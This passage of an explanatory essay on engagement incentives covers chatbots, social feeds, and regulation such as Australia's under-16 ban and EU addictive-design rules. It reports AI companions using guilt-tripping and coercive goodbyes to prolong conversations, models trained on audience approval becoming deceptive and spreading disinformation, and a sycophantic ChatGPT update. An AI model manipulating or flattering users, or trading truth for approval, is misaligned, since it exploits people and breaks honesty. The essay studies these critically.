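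According to the paper's summary, manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times, which evidently refers to the number of messages. The largest gain in time was 82 seconds. If 12% to 23% of conversations include a goodbye and 37% of the replies are manipulative, then about 4% to 9% of conversations are affected. Even if each of those gained 82 seconds, the average conversation would be at most about seven seconds longer, so these farewells can't account for long sessions on companion apps. However, the experiment used paid participants who were new to the companion. People who have talked to the same one for a year may respond more strongly, especially to guilt, which had no detectable effect in the experiment.

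These tactics are also risky for companies. In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app and criticize it to others. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect. Competition could therefore discourage the crudest tactics, because annoyed users can switch to another companion. But companion apps lose many of their users over time anyway, which gives companies a reason to prolong conversations while they can. The evidence does not show which effect is larger.

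### Training models to win an audience

Batu El and James Zou simulated competition for approval in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience, also played by a language model, chose between competing versions, and El and Zou trained the models on its preferences. The models became more persuasive but less truthful, even though El and Zou had instructed them to stick to the facts.

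| Task | Gain with the audience | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6% |

These are relative increases, so the largest may have started from a low rate. Real customers might also punish exaggeration more than the simulated audience did, particularly if they had to use the product and could refuse to buy from the seller again. The simulations tested a single choice, so a false claim had no later consequences.

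El and Zou present the result as a consequence of competition, but the training needs only two messages and an audience that prefers one of them. A monopolist that tested two drafts of its own advertisement would collect the same kind of data and could train the same kind of model. The problem comes from optimizing for approval without checking the truth. It can arise without rivals, though they make it harder for any one company to stop, because a more honest message may lose the sale. Something similar happened in practice with the GPT-4o update, when a signal of approval made the model less candid even though the training involved no rival.

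### Ads, agents and stated aims in late 2026

Advertising has become a much larger part of the chatbot business this year. ChatGPT's ad platform launched in February and had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure is based on an unusually busy shopping period, so it probably overstates what the business will earn in a year.

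ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $2 billion a year is at most about $2 per user. Meta's 2024 ad revenue was roughly $50 for each of Facebook's about three billion users. OpenAI has a lot of room to grow, and an obvious temptation to do so by copying the feeds.

ChatGPT's ads, however, do not earn the same amount for every minute of use. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, and advertisers then compete in an auction. A two-minute conversation about replacing a boiler may therefore earn more than a two-hour one about a break-up. OpenAI describes people coming to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. Selling ads this way should weaken the company's incentive to prolong conversations for their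 own sake, though longer ones also give the system more chances to find something to advertise.

OpenAI also says that it doesn't optimize ChatGPT for time spent. In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, the company said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It added that it watches whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly. When it announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it repeated that it does not optimize for time spent.

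The court said that Meta aims to get people to spend as much time on its apps as possible, and that it tunes its feed algorithms to show them what they most want to see. A chatbot company that tracks return visits also competes for people's time, but Chai's results suggest that pursuing return visits rewards different behaviour from pursuing time spent. A stated policy is weak evidence on its own, because outsiders cannot see which measures decide whether an update is released. In April 2025, OpenAI released the update even though its published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery.

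The cost of providing each reply is more reliable evidence against the idea that companies are competing for users' time, because it affects a company whatever its intentions. Advertising changes this only if the extra conversation brings in more money than it costs.

Personal agents such as Meta's Muse give companies another reason not to measure success by time spent, because an agent that handles a task for its user should need less attention the better it works. Meta also gains if people spend some of the time they save on Instagram, while a company without a feed does not get this benefit. Meta therefore has less to lose from an efficient agent than its reliance on advertising might suggest, and perhaps more reason to offer one.

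### Whether people become addicted to chatbots

Some researchers believe that certain users are much more dependent on chatbots than these measures of engagement suggest. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes people who escape into role-play, rely on a chatbot as a friend or partner, or can't stop asking it questions. According to Neuroscience News, the researchers drew on hundreds of users' experiences and found the standard signs of behavioural addiction, including damage to work or relationships and failed attempts to quit. They partly blame companies' design choices, such as messages that make people feel guilty about deleting an account.

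The psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies and found too little evidence to establish either true attachment to AI or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026). They define attachment as wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, relying on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffering when separated. They define problematic use as losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite harm. Feeling comforted by a chatbot or using it every day does not meet either definition.

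The two positions are less opposed than they look. Accounts from users who feel harmed can show that serious cases exist, but not how common they are or whether the chatbot caused them. The review assessed whether a small group of studies had measured what they claimed to. It covered physical robots as well as chatbots and did not try to include every study, and the records of its original database search had been lost. It concludes that addiction remains unproven, not that chatbots are harmless. In CNA's 2026 commentary *If AI is addictive, who is responsible*, an academic argues that a significant amount of data links heavy use to "behaviour associated with addiction". That claim is more modest than a diagnosis, and the review does not rule it out.

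Part of the disagreement comes from poor measurement. Some questionnaires adapt older ones about social media or smartphones. Some newer ones may confuse emotional with functional dependence, according to another 2026 review, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. A programmer who would struggle to finish a project without an AI assistant could score much like somebody who cannot sleep without talking to a companion chatbot. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes studies that treat a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of a deeper bond, but people who leave their phone at home may feel something similar.

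Convenience is a weaker explanation for how users react to changes in companion apps. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users described grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes these reactions as similar to withdrawal, though not necessarily a diagnosable condition. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users also grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. Distress at separation is one of the four signs of attachment, so these reactions are partial evidence for it, but people also grieve for friends, pets and cancelled television series without being addicted to them.

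The most serious concern is for people who are already vulnerable. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a risk of psychosis. They base this on early clinical observations, which justify investigating the risk but can't show how large it is.

Whether chatbots are clinically addictive matters greatly for treatment but less for the economics of attention. The farewell messages come close to being addictive in Ichihashi and Kim's sense, because people stayed longer without enjoying it. The tactic didn't depend on their having a disorder.

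## Tests of feeds and chatbots designed for wellbeing

A company can improve its product and still lose users' time, because people spend some of that time against their own wishes. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate how much in *Digital addiction*, using a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants to cut back on social media for three weeks, and those people still used it less after the payments stopped. This is a sign of habit, meaning that using an app less today makes it easier to use it less tomorrow. Other participants got a tool for setting their own daily limits. They weren't paid to use it, but 89% did, and their time on the apps fell and stayed lower than the control group's. They were also willing to pay to keep the tool, which suggests they weren't happy with how much they had been using the apps.

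The economists combined these results with a model of behaviour and concluded that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This excess varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over an hour for 32%.

The 48 minutes is a model estimate based on the assumption that people judge how much to use the apps better when they set a limit than when they are scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective users relies on much the same assumption. The apps also included web browsers, so some of the time was not spent on social media. But when people cut back, they reported less lost sleep and less mindless use, and their overall wellbeing improved modestly, so the conclusion doesn't rest on the model alone.

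A limit-setting tool doesn't change how a platform ranks posts, but it lets users override the ranking. How many do so depends on how the company offers the choice. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from leaked documents, published research and a workshop with staff from seven platforms. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. A company can therefore announce a wellbeing feature that barely affects its business because almost nobody turns it on.

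### Asking people what they want to see

The other approach is to change the ranking itself. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what people choose, and stated preferences, which are what they say they want. An engagement-based feed relies on revealed preferences. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such a feed serves users' stated preferences.

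In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger and also made readers angrier.

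Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and the ten highest scores made up the feed. A real platform can't ask about every post, so it would have to predict the answers and add them to its usual formula:

new score = engagement score + w × (chance of "yes" − chance of "no")

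This could reverse the ranking of the holiday photograph and the provocative political post from the example of X's formula. The photograph had an engagement score of 0.12 and the post 0.22. The chances of each answer are invented.

| | Holiday photograph | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement score | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Chance the user wants more like it | 70% | 30% |
| Chance the user does not | 10% | 50% |
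| Predicted stated value | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| New score if w = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| New score if w = 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The photograph ranks above the political post once w passes about 0.13. Below that, the user still sees the political post first, even though the company can truthfully say that it takes users' stated wishes into account.

The answers are hard to predict. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. A company that gives such noisy predictions a large weight will often demote posts the user would have liked.

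The feed built from stated preferences had less anger and more happiness than Twitter's. It also had less partisan hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. People asked what they want may well choose a feed that shields them from opposing views. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing more from the reader's own side. But they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them from the engagement algorithm, so a platform might get better results by choosing from all its available tweets.

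Nobody used this feed, so its effects on wellbeing and time spent are unknown. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that young American adults could turn their values into concrete ranking choices, but they were arranging news feeds for imagined people, which is easier than choosing for yourself because the temptation is missing.

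Chronological feeds are known to reduce engagement. In 2020, Facebook users who were switched to a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on the platform over three months, and Instagram users spent 10% less. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement in a seven-week experiment on X in 2023. But a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for one designed for wellbeing. Facebook's version showed people 70% more content from untrustworthy sources because it also lacked the quality filters in the usual ranking.

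### Surveys in Facebook's video ranking

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a live feed that uses survey answers to rank videos. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict these ratings from the main system's existing predictions and some added information about the user and the video. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down.

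In Meta's test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention (more people kept coming back) but gives no figure. It did not report any effect on wellbeing, and a video can match someone's interests and still keep them up too late. The ratings also seem likely to come from the same question that the model had learned to predict, which would make their improvement less impressive.

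The choice of question matters a great deal. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, a team at Meta, compared three:

- How well does this video match your interests?
- Was this video worth your time?
- How likely are you to return to the platform to view more posts like this?

Researchers tested whether each survey answer helped predict if the person would come back the next day. Without any survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, but adding the answer about whether the video was worth the person's time left it at 78%.

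The team built its ranking change around the question about returning. If p is the predicted chance of a favourable answer, then

new score = usual score + α if p is above 0.76

new score = usual score − β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38

where α and β set the size of the boost and the penalty. Videos in between keep their usual score. In a 14-day test, the number of sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Reports of bad content fell by 1.4%, and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

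People probably saw fewer videos they disliked, which is a modest benefit. But of the three questions, the one about time comes closest to measuring whether people benefited, and it was rejected because it did not predict whether they would come back. A company that chooses its surveys this way will get a better measure of retention and may still call it a measure of what users value. Bakhshi and colleagues describe their question as capturing long-term user value, although it is only about coming back.

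Surveys can also mislead in more ordinary ways. Many people answer 4 or 5 out of 5 regardless of what they have just watched, so YouTube has offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a change it already wanted to make.

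Random surveys are hard for outsiders to manipulate because nobody can choose when to be asked. Buttons such as "report" and "block" are easier to abuse. Groups of users coordinate to press them and bury posts they disagree with. Some platforms now limit how much these signals count or give less weight to users who misuse them.

### Feeds that promote constructive posts

The largest independent test of alternative feeds began as a competition for researchers. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three competition entries and two designs of their own on 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or, in the control group, left the feeds unchanged.

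Two of the designs reordered posts with software that rates qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of these also subtracted points for insults, moral outrage and similar traits. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. It scored each post from 1 to 5 for each party and used the lower score, so a post needed high scores for both. The fourth inserted posts that contradict political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

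The table shows the effect of each. The wellbeing score comes from five questions on topics such as feeling cheerful and waking up rested. The experience index combines questions about good and bad experiences on the three platforms. Both are in standard deviations.

| Change to the feed | Wellbeing | Experience | Facebook, min/day | X, min/day | Reddit, min/day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
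| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | +0.003 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Posts both parties might value | −0.013 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | +0.013 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Added news | −0.016 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

None of the changes had a detectable effect on wellbeing. The estimated effect across all five is −0.003, with a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.03. An improvement as large as the 0.06 from leaving Facebook before the 2020 election is therefore unlikely, though the questions differed between the two studies. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. The same changes on every device might have a larger effect.

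The designs slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 standard deviations, which was the aim of most of them. But people's experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, especially with the design that added news and the one that added posts challenging stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. A feed can evidently be better for public life but less pleasant to read, so studies need to test separately whether it is prosocial and whether it is good for the user.

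The paper's summary figures for time may describe only two of the five designs. The summary gives overall effects of −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, +0.32 on X and −0.20 on Reddit. These are almost identical to the figures reported elsewhere in the paper for the first two designs alone, although the other three had quite different effects. A simple average of all five designs gives only +0.13 minutes for X and −0.29 for Facebook.

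On their computers, participants in these comparisons averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook and 3 on X. Four of the five designs cut Facebook time by 5% to 8%. The design that also demoted toxic posts increased time on X by 16%. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could serve society better without losing business.

That may be true of X, but the experiment can't show what X would gain by acting alone, because each participant's three feeds changed together. If Facebook became duller, people may have moved some of their time to X regardless of the changes to X's own feed. To find out, the researchers would have needed to change one platform's feed for some participants and another's for others.

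Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with more encouraging results for users. Researchers built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply ranking algorithms, and randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters while favouring constructive posts. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

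Enjoyment is closer to wellbeing than clicks are, but it is still a judgement of the product rather than of the person's life. It is also unclear how much engagement a platform would lose by switching to this feed. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, but the researchers' own version may have been worse at holding people than the ones that large companies have refined for years.

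Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, have since released MySky, a tool that lets Bluesky users inspect and adjust their own feeds. DiResta and Kramer (2026) announced it in September in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. It is too new to have measured results, and on most platforms no more than a few percent of people use ranking controls.

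### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of what a company might lose. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random half of 742 people. It hid any post or comment that a model estimated more than 30% of human readers would call toxic, which removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that people would have seen.

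Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. People saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing, an increase of 22%. Most of the extra time went to other social media sites, such as Reddit.

This substitution limits the benefit as well as the revenue, because a company that cleans up its feed sends some of its users to feeds that have not been cleaned up. The gain elsewhere was larger than Facebook's loss, so some of it must have come from Twitter, YouTube or other activities, and dividing the gain by the loss would not give a diversion ratio. The extension also changed all three platforms at once. If Facebook alone had hidden toxic posts, people could have moved to an unchanged Twitter or YouTube.

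The lost revenue per person was small. People saw 2.3 fewer Facebook ads a day, and Facebook ads in the United States cost about $6.72 per thousand views in 2022, so the loss was about 1.5 cents a day, or $5.60 a year. For a hundred million users, that would be $560 million a year, although the estimate covers only computers, and the people studied were unusually heavy computer users. Advertisers might also pay more to appear in a cleaner feed, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that effect would probably be small.

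The extension experiment doesn't show whether users benefited. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, the researchers showed some participants more toxic posts than others, and those who saw more were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was suggestive evidence that people would want more money to read similar hateful posts again than neutral ones. Swearing made no difference to the amount they wanted, and people found a post with swearing more entertaining than the polite version. So hateful posts may hold attention and leave people worse off, while swearing may just be fun. A filter that treats both as toxic gives up engagement in both cases, but may benefit users only by removing the hateful posts.

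Removing toxic posts reduced engagement on Twitter in this experiment, whereas in the later trial, moving them down and putting constructive posts in their place increased time spent on X. Both results can be right, because the later trial removed no posts and the company had changed its name, its owner and much of its algorithm in between.

### Losses that reverse

These experiments lasted from six weeks to six months. Companies can measure effects for longer, and some have found that an early loss later became a gain. The table gives three examples that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

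| Change | Use at first | Use later |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed several quality signals for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed | Time down 3% after ten days | Still falling when the test ended |

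The first two rows show the same effect in opposite directions. Trashy videos and clickbait get people to watch or click today but give them less reason to come back, so a feed without them eventually does better. The third row shows that an early loss can also keep growing. Habit makes this more likely, because people who use an app less this month will find it easier to use it less next month. A quality improvement increases use in the long run only if it draws people back more than the weakened habit keeps them away.

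Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In a test that short, YouTube would have seen only the loss, and Facebook would have concluded that its quality signals were a mistake. Many platforms use such signals anyway, partly because they trust experience over short tests and partly to satisfy advertisers and regulators. A company that is losing users to a rival may be less willing to wait three months, since the people who leave could be forming a habit elsewhere.

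Higher retention doesn't prove that users are better off either. When Facebook reworked its ranking around what it called meaningful social interactions, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing after six months. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of unpleasant comparisons with other people by 2% but didn't change general wellbeing. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that narrow goals work better. Platforms can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, for instance, but can rarely change measured happiness.

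This is partly because happiness depends on so much besides a feed. An average effect too small to detect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a change improves wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations for one user in ten and does nothing for the rest, the average improves by only 0.02, which even the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could not have distinguished from zero. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a third of people lose more than an hour a day to self-control problems, so researchers might look for benefits among them first.

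### Chatbots

There is far less evidence on redesigned chatbots, and the easiest features to add may not be the most useful. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions, but it gave no figures on whether people took them or felt better for it. These reminders don't change how the model is trained, so the conversation is just as absorbing for anyone who dismisses them. People in the limit-setting experiment cut back, but they had chosen their own limits.

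Developers can make a model less flattering by giving users' ratings less weight in training. OpenAI did not report how withdrawing its sycophantic update affected use or wellbeing. Early users had seemed to like that version, so a more candid model may get lower ratings at first, just as YouTube's cleaner recommendations got less watch time. A company could use a holdout group to test whether people later come back more often because they trust the more candid model.

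Chai's experiments with its companion app offer limited evidence. Like YouTube, Chai found that short-term engagement, in its case conversation length, was a poor predictor of which users would stay. But Chai didn't measure how users felt, and a companion that people can't stop visiting would also have high retention.

A company would probably lose little by giving up emotional appeals, even if no rival did the same. Manipulative farewells from AI companions kept people in the conversation for at most 82 seconds longer on average and made them more inclined to quit. The effect of dropping these tactics on users' wellbeing is unknown. For a lonely person who talks to the same companion every night, a polite goodbye may matter much less than what the companion says in the two hours before it.

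The audit of how companion apps reply to a goodbye is a simple benchmark for respecting users' time. Such tests are cheap to run and allow comparisons that companies would not publish themselves, but they score the apps' replies rather than the effects on users. An app could pass by saying goodbye politely, then send a message an hour later saying it felt hurt. A benchmark that penalized long conversations would wrongly mark down an assistant that took the time to help someone with a difficult tax return.

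Asking users how they feel can also mislead, because their answers depend on when they are asked. A developer that rewards its model for relieving loneliness in the short term could leave users lonelier a year later, even if their short-term wellbeing scores stayed excellent throughout.

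## Rules that bind all competitors at once

A company that makes its feed less gripping loses some of its users' time to rivals that change nothing. If a law required every company to make the same change, users couldn't switch to a more gripping feed, so each company would lose less of their time than if it had changed alone. Companies can't easily arrange this among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to make their products less attractive could break antitrust law.

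How much they would get back depends on the diversion ratio. Suppose several similar feeds would each lose L minutes by changing alone, and a share D of those minutes would go to the other feeds. If all of them change, each one loses L minutes and picks up about D × L from the others:

loss under a common rule ≈ L × (1 − D)

If attention were a fixed pool, D would be one and the companies would lose none of their users' time under the rule. Users would save no time either, though their feeds might be better. Based on how much time moved to other big social apps and YouTube in the payment experiment, a common rule would spare Facebook about a fifth of the time it would lose if bound alone, and Instagram a little under half. These shares are probably too high, because the rival apps in the experiment remained as engaging as before. Companies therefore have reason to oppose such a rule even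 when it also binds their competitors.

### When users want everyone to leave

Users can also face a coordination problem. A student may keep TikTok only because her friends use it, and wish that none of them did. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then after the researchers had offered to pay the other participants to leave too. They also asked how students valued a shutdown of every participant's account, including their own.

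A student who named a minimum price for leaving might later get a randomly chosen offer of real money. She would be paid to leave only if the offer met her price, so she could lose a deal she wanted by exaggerating. The researchers said they would carry out the shutdown at any university where they recruited two thirds of the students.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
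| Only the user leaves | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user leaves, and others have been asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants leave (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants leave (with non-users' answers included) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The first and third rows together show what it costs to be the one who leaves:

value of being off the app while others use it = value of the app's existence − value of using it

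Compared with a month in which nobody has TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when she and everyone else use it. If she stayed away while everyone else carried on, she would be another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so she keeps using it. The equivalent total for Instagram is $53.

A general dislike of phones doesn't seem to explain why students wanted Instagram shut down, because they placed a high positive value on the existence of map apps. Doubt that the shutdown would happen doesn't seem to explain it either. Students put the chance at only about 45%, but those who thought it more likely wanted it more.

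The size of the trap is less certain. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief by the same economists, reports that 60% of TikTok users would have paid for the shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Perhaps some users wanted a month off but not a permanent loss. The pattern is reversed for Instagram, where 46% would have paid and 57% preferred a world without it. On both platforms, many users would lose something they value if everybody had to leave.

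Among users who wished the app didn't exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. This reason is hard to extend to AI companions, because people don't miss news of social events by not talking to one. The case for rules that bind all companion apps therefore has to rest on competition between the companies or on users' lack of self-control.

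(Some of the economists have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups of people to take time off social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.)

### Australia's age limit

Australia's minimum age of 16 is the closest thing to a collective exit so far. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop younger children from holding accounts, though children and parents face no penalty. The regulator considers ten platforms covered, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026) explains that messaging services and online games are exempt and that parents can't waive the limit.

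The official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and about three months later. The share with an account on a covered platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. But most of the 13% who had lost or given up all such accounts still used the platforms without one. Only 3% of the sample, or roughly 6% of those who started with an account, had stopped using the platforms altogether.

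The children who still had accounts had rarely needed clever workarounds. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had accounts that listed them as 16 or over. Only 7% had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports a separate study of 408 adolescents, in which more than 85% of under-16s still used the restricted platforms. Daily use was stable at ages 12 and 13, slightly lower at 14 and 15, and higher among those over 16. That oldest group could keep its accounts, so its increase suggests that the law may have held back use among 14- and 15-year-olds by slightly more than their own decline shows. The comparison is rough because use tends to change with age anyway.

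Early industry data made the law look much more effective. Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, Snapchat after social media ban* (2026) reported that only a fifth of under-16s were still on social media after two months. YouTube, which anyone can watch without an account, explains part of the difference from the official survey. But 34.6% of children in that survey had used TikTok in the past four weeks. The survey's higher figures are more believable because children were more likely to hide forbidden use than to invent it.

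### Where Australian teenagers' time went

The official survey asked about a range of other activities, on and off the internet.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Used any covered platform in past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used YouTube | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Used TikTok | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Used Reddit (covered) | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Used Pinterest (not covered) | 16.6% | 21.8% |
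| Messaged daily or more often | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |

Messaging and gaming became significantly more frequent, but the use of AI chatbots and companions did not, and neither did sport, music, or time spent in person with friends and family. Children did more homework, but the first survey had run into the summer holidays. The return to school might also explain some of the extra messaging, and without a comparison group, its effect can't be separated from the rule's.

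Even the increase in messaging may not have replaced social media use. Messaging rose significantly only among girls, who reported using social media as often as before. Boys cut back on social media, but the survey can't show how they spent the time instead. It measured hours of use only at the follow-up, when children who used social media reported an average of 2 hours and 9 minutes on a school day. A diversion ratio can't be calculated without measuring how much time social media lost. The evaluation also includes phone-tracking data, which could eventually provide that measurement.

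There is little sign so far that children are moving to obscure feeds. At the follow-up, 1.9% of children used Lemon8, which the survey had just added, and none used Yubo. According to an internal February briefing reported by Digital Journal, users tried apps the law didn't cover and then "largely returned to major, established platforms". The briefing relied on downloads, which show neither age nor use. Children who still have TikTok don't need a substitute, so the flat figure for chatbots is weak evidence about what would happen if enforcement worked.

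The economists' idea of a trap helps to explain why a ban that most people ignore is hard to fix. The few who obey it are worst off, because they are off the app while their friends are on it. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues report in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* that teenagers wanted two out of three of their peers to comply before they would, and thought that those who complied were less popular. Two months later, compliance was down to about 5%.

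However, beliefs in Australia shifted more than behaviour. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If these beliefs last, children will feel they lose less by leaving, and stricter age checks might meet less resistance. But among parents whose children used social media, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23% to a third.

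Wellbeing and sleep did not change, which tells us little about the benefits of leaving social media when so few children left.

### Europe's rules on addictive design

The European Union has mostly tried to change how platforms are designed rather than restrict who can use them. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their designs create, and to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. In 2024 TikTok agreed under the Act to withdraw from the EU a scheme that gave people points for watching videos. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations broke the law.

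Such cases proceed company by company. If TikTok had to give up infinite scroll a year before Instagram did, it would suffer the competitive disadvantage that a common rule is supposed to remove.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would be more general. It contains nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It is not yet law, because Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions. As Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) points out, it and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their binding text. Violators could be fined up to 6% of global turnover in cross-border cases.

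The proposal includes an off switch for addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its effect would depend on the default setting, because far more people keep a feature that is on by default than turn one on themselves, as with Meta's hidden like counts. If nearly everyone ignored the switch, the rule would bind all competitors but barely change how they compete. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the plan still leaves too much of the work to users.

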